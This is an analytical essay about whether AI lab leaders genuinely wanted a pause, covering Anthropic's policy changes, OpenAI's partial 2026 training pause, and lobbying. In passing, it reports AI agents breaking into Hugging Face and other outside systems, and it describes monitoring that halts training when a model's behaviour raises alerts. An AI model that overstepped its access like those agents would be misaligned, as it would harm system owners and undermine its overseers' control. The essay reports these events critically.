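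The bigger difficulty for Tegmark's claim is that these are views from 2026. Amodei wrote in September that he thought pausing or slowing AI "made little sense back then", in 2023. He questioned what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment (whether their behaviour matches what people intend) felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He said he had changed his mind in recent months because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do.

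Memory of such things is not always reliable. Amodei had said at Davos, months before either event, that he would prefer a slower pace. An executive who kept building through 2023 also has a reason to say that stopping would have been pointless. But he was now asking the public to trust his concern, and claiming he had wanted to slow down all along would have been more flattering. His account also agrees with what Altman told the Senate at the time, when Altman asked what would happen after the six months.

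Two of the three best-known lab heads of 2023 are on record against the pause that Tegmark proposed. They may have told him something different in private. Altman was speaking to senators who might regulate him, and Amodei was looking back after three years. But they belong among Tegmark's reluctant "corporate leaders" only if their public statements were misleading.

Amodei (2026) still opposed a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, where he described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". An executive who considers a pause undesirable would turn it down even if it were feasible, so his position does not fit Tegmark's claim that executives want a pause but cannot stop alone. His reasons were his concern about authoritarian states, the benefits of AI, and his belief that it can be built safely. He added that if Anthropic ever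 came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". He did not make that promise conditional on rivals stopping too, so by his own account Anthropic could stop alone.

### Executives who deny the trap

Amodei accepts that there is a race to the bottom, in which competition makes companies less careful, but he believes a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

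This is plausible for practices that a rival can adopt without falling far behind, such as publishing more safety research or letting in outside evaluators. A long pause is different because a lab could lose the lead that helps it attract recruits.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, rejects the idea that labs are trapped in a race. He wrote in September that safe training is each lab's own responsibility, that each has an incentive to go no faster than safety allows, and that each has "the ability to take its own actions" to keep to that pace. He added that AI companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. This argument has some merit. In the earlier illustration, one lab's care could be wasted because a catastrophe hurt both labs, whoever caused it. If the careless lab had to pay for its own accidents and its rivals didn't, each lab would have a reason to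 be careful whatever the others did, and labs wouldn't need to coordinate a slowdown.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said each company should pace itself until it is confident that it is releasing something the market would appreciate. He argued that no new laws are necessary because "the market forces are already there", and that companies can have innovation and safety at the same time. His argument has some merit. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files has good reason to avoid one that deletes them, so a lab that takes an extra month to fix that problem may sell more in the end.

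Both arguments work best for harm that is limited and easy to trace. A court can't make a company pay more than it has, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Amodei worries that, even without an extinction, a swarm of agents could soon take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, much of it to people who never bought anything from the company responsible. Customers also can't punish a company for a mistake before its product reaches them. Nolan says one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

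Zuckerberg and Huang have interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that would be slowing down. Meta was behind its competitors, and its technology chief had admitted in January that its Llama 4 model was a "disappointment", as Transformer reported. But these interests don't make them wrong, any more than Amodei's make him wrong. Zuckerberg's statements count against the broadest reading of Tegmark's remark, because he runs a company that trains large models and says both that he doesn't want a coordinated slowdown and that nothing prevents a lab from being careful alone.

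His chief scientist, Zhao, seems to disagree with him about the second point. In July, Zhao signed a statement that cites "intense competitive pressure", and Axios took the signatories to mean that no lab could risk slowing down by itself.

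## What the companies did when they could have slowed down

Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter "even as he was launching xAI", according to PoweredbyAI's *Elon Musk’s only AI expert witness at the OpenAI trial*. Because he was founding a frontier lab, he had one of the best chances of any signatory to act on the letter. Hagy (2023) reported that by 18 July Musk and Altman were racing each other to build superintelligence.

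A pause would have barely held xAI back. The letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI was just starting and nowhere near training one. A six-month pause at OpenAI would have helped it catch up. Musk may also have sincerely feared the technology, and he hadn't expected anyone to agree to the pause. But his signature is weak evidence that he would have stopped his own lab if it had been ahead.

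Musk was questioned about this in spring 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its non-profit mission. OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the open letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. When Musk's lawyer insisted that extinction was a real risk, the judge replied that it was "also ironic that your client is developing the same technology", Piedmont Exedra reported. The jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*, so the verdict did not establish anyone's motives.

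### What Altman wrote in 2015

The lawsuit also revealed private emails from before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI". He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI and promised that it would comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation.

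Altman wasn't writing for senators or reporters, so this is better evidence of what he believed than anything he said in 2023. It supports part of Tegmark's account, because Altman already thought nobody could stop AI. But in May 2015 he was still deciding whether to enter a race, and by staying out he would have given up little except the chance to build the technology himself.

Altman entered the race because he didn't want Google to win. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster becomes more likely when another team joins, and also when teams more strongly dislike losing to a particular rival. Altman could reply that a second, more careful lab would make the outcome safer, and it might if it really were more careful.

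In a later email to Musk, two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, raised the same worry. They described OpenAI's goal as making the future good and avoiding "an AGI dictatorship", and reminded Musk of his fear that Demis Hassabis might create one. They didn't want Musk to be able to become a dictator either. A pause doesn't remove this kind of fear, because whoever is ahead when the pause ends can still win.

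On 24 June 2015, Altman also proposed waiting until the new lab was going to release a letter about regulation, with a message beginning "now that we are doing this", according to Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. Musk agreed. An innocent explanation is that people might listen more to someone who runs a lab. But someone who mainly wanted restraint would have wanted the rules before adding another competitor.

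### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

On 21 September 2023, the Guardian published Tegmark's remark that "no company can pause alone". Two days earlier, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had come into force, in which the company promised to pause alone if necessary. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

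The promise had an escape clause. At first, it let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the clause to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. After that, Anthropic's promise to pause alone applied only while its rivals were behind it or equally careful.

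In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise altogether. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests of its models often couldn't show whether they had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It added that the US government had shifted its priorities towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. A RAND report described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued in the new policy that if it slowed down and others didn't, less responsible developers might take the lead, and it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

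Only the argument about rivals would explain why a company could not stop alone. If Anthropic had no competitors, the tests would be just as unreliable and the security just as hard to achieve, but it could wait until somebody solved these problems without being overtaken. The argument also assumes that Anthropic is safer than whoever would overtake it, which every lab has a reason to believe about itself.

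Williams and Freund report a less flattering reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they concluded that admitting this was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

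Under the new policy, Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. This fits the theory, in which a lab well ahead of its rivals can be careful without falling behind. It also makes the excuse easier to check, because by September 2026 Karpf thought Anthropic was winning. In April, Anthropic had clarified that it could still pause development whenever it saw fit, but this did not commit it to doing so.

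On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which called for a way to coordinate a pause. The post, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, warned that AI systems might become able to design and build their own successors. It said the world should "have the option" to slow down or pause, though Fortune (2026) went further and described the company as urging an industrywide pause. According to a copy on longform.social, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down" if developers had a way to verify that others had done so too.

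This is closer to a conditional pause than anything the lab heads publicly offered in 2023. But it is an expectation, which is weaker than a promise, and the verification systems did not exist. Favaro and Clark conceded that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

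The post appeared in the week Anthropic filed to go public, after a funding round that valued the company at close to $1 trillion. Rob Enderle, an analyst, told SiliconANGLE that the post was mostly marketing, meant to convince investors that Anthropic was at the leading edge. Another analyst, Holger Mueller, pointed out that a freeze would help Anthropic keep its lead in selling AI to businesses. Both suspicions are reasonable, although outside verification would also bind Anthropic.

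The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a test that Anthropic could have met without a treaty. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research but let everyone else do so. A rival could still use the model to build a better one, so the frontier would not stop advancing "by definition", as Howard thought. But he was right that Anthropic could slow its own research, and it was using its best model to speed that research up.

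### What it cost to hold back

OpenAI paused some of its work in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company was pausing portions of its work on Astra, its next model, but would eventually release the model. Eight days later, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that some aspects of training had stopped for two weeks, and that the company's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, were still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

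No law required OpenAI to pause, but it had found that Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its own safety policy, which committed it to pausing development to work on safeguards. It could have rewritten the policy instead, as Anthropic had done with its own in February. Anthropic had no matching threshold. According to Williams and Freund, it had never made cyber operations a formal category in its policy, and the rewrite removed the references to them.

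OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computing power it used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is not much for a company valued at over $850 billion. The new monitoring may be a more lasting burden, since OpenAI said it would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some aspects of training. Staff must also halt a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a model's behaviour is a false alarm. A rival that skips these measures can do more training with the same chips.

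OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Axios reported major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. The company had not visibly fallen behind its competitors because of its partial pause. This counts against a literal reading of "no company can pause alone", but we can infer little about the effects of a six-month pause from one that lasted two weeks.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had become the second leading lab to reveal a temporary pause in some of its advanced training. Anthropic had its own reason to pause, because it had disclosed that its models had also broken into outside systems during tests. The pause therefore does not show that the other lab's restraint had reassured Anthropic, as in a stag hunt.

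Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also held back a model, Claude Mythos. On 7 April it revealed that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Keeping such a model from the general public gives up sales, and no rival or regulator had forced Anthropic to do it. But Anthropic still used the model itself. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. A lab that delays a release can therefore continue its research as fast as before, or faster, while its competitors go without the model.

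The government caused other delays in 2026. The White House asked OpenAI to put off the broad release of GPT-5.6, and a directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. These delays show that Washington can hold back competing labs, but not what the executives wanted. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the news "hugely bearish" for investors. Investors who dislike delays that affect several labs would presumably dislike a chief executive's choice to delay alone even more, so the shareholder pressure Tegmark described is probably real.

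### Asking for rules and lobbying against them

A company that wants to show restraint but can't do so alone should welcome a law that also binds its rivals. But Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote in September that tech companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists and trade associations "to do the very opposite". Axios reported that his example was OpenAI, which had tried to weaken or block bills in Massachusetts and other states that would have required outside audits.

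Opposing audits is awkward for OpenAI because Altman asked the Senate for them in 2023. A company can support audits and still object to how a particular bill would arrange them, or prefer one federal rule to a different one in every state. But OpenAI instead replied that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that "My preferred policy is to have one." Such reports are useful, but the company would still decide what outsiders see, which is the problem an audit is meant to solve.

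Williams and Freund criticized Anthropic more mildly in the spring, arguing that if only common rules can solve the problem, as the company says, it should be pushing harder for them. In July, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips that help China, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, whose voluntary reviews could later become binding. Altman wanted the government, not any one company, to have the tools for pacing AI development and decide when to use them.

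Proposals like these invite the charge of regulatory capture, in which firms gain an advantage by shaping the rules meant to restrain them. Sacks had accused Anthropic of this before its June post, arguing that it was using fear to get rules that would effectively ban cheaper open-source models, which compete with its own.

Sacks and Bores accuse the companies of nearly opposite things, but both could be right, because a company might support rules that burden its competitors and fight rules that burden itself. Support for chip controls is weak evidence that a lab wants restraint, since an American lab loses little when a Chinese lab can't buy chips. Support for mandatory audits would be better evidence, because the lab would be audited too.

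In December 2025 Tegmark blamed the race to the bottom on the lack of regulation. If he is right, a company whose lobbying helps defeat regulation is helping to keep itself in the race. Its executives may still be unable to stop alone, but they can't blame only their rivals.

### After Sacks's dare

Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic on 12 September to slow down alone, though he didn't think slowing down was a good idea. He had spent the day promoting the argument that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up, and he had criticised the government's earlier restrictions on new models for similar reasons.

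Altman had partly answered him in August. DIGIT reported that Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", so he evidently believed that a lab could do something alone. His chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on the same occasion for tools to coordinate pacing across labs and countries, which suggests that OpenAI saw its own pause as a first step and thought wider coordination was still needed.

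Amodei gave a different answer in his essay of 12 September, writing that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. This limits how far the companies can slow down together, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't give up a week or a month of its own lead, if it had one.

Berkowitz reported that Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This is a real concession, and for now it spares him from public shareholders who might punish him for being careful, but it does not delay any model.

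TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted on 16 September that nobody had said which upcoming model would be delayed by the new caution. Without that information, outsiders can hardly measure a slowdown. A lab can finish a model on its original schedule and say it could have finished sooner, and only its staff would know whether that was true.

The pauses that did happen were too short to show up in the usual measures. According to Anthropic's June post, the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete had been doubling about every four months, down from an earlier rate of every seven months. On that trend, if a lab made no progress for two weeks, its model could handle tasks about 8% shorter than it could have without the pause. OpenAI stopped only some of its training, so the effect was probably smaller.

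OpenAI also had more powerful systems than the one it released. In early September, days after GPT-6 Astra came out, it revealed that one of them had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI may have trained that model before the August pause, so the result doesn't show that it broke its word. But by mid-September no lab had slowed down in a way outsiders could measure.

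Some people inside the companies were also dissatisfied. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", which suggests he thought maximum speed was still acceptable for a while. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month, saying of OpenAI and Anthropic that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. But he stayed, believing the company was "trying its best".
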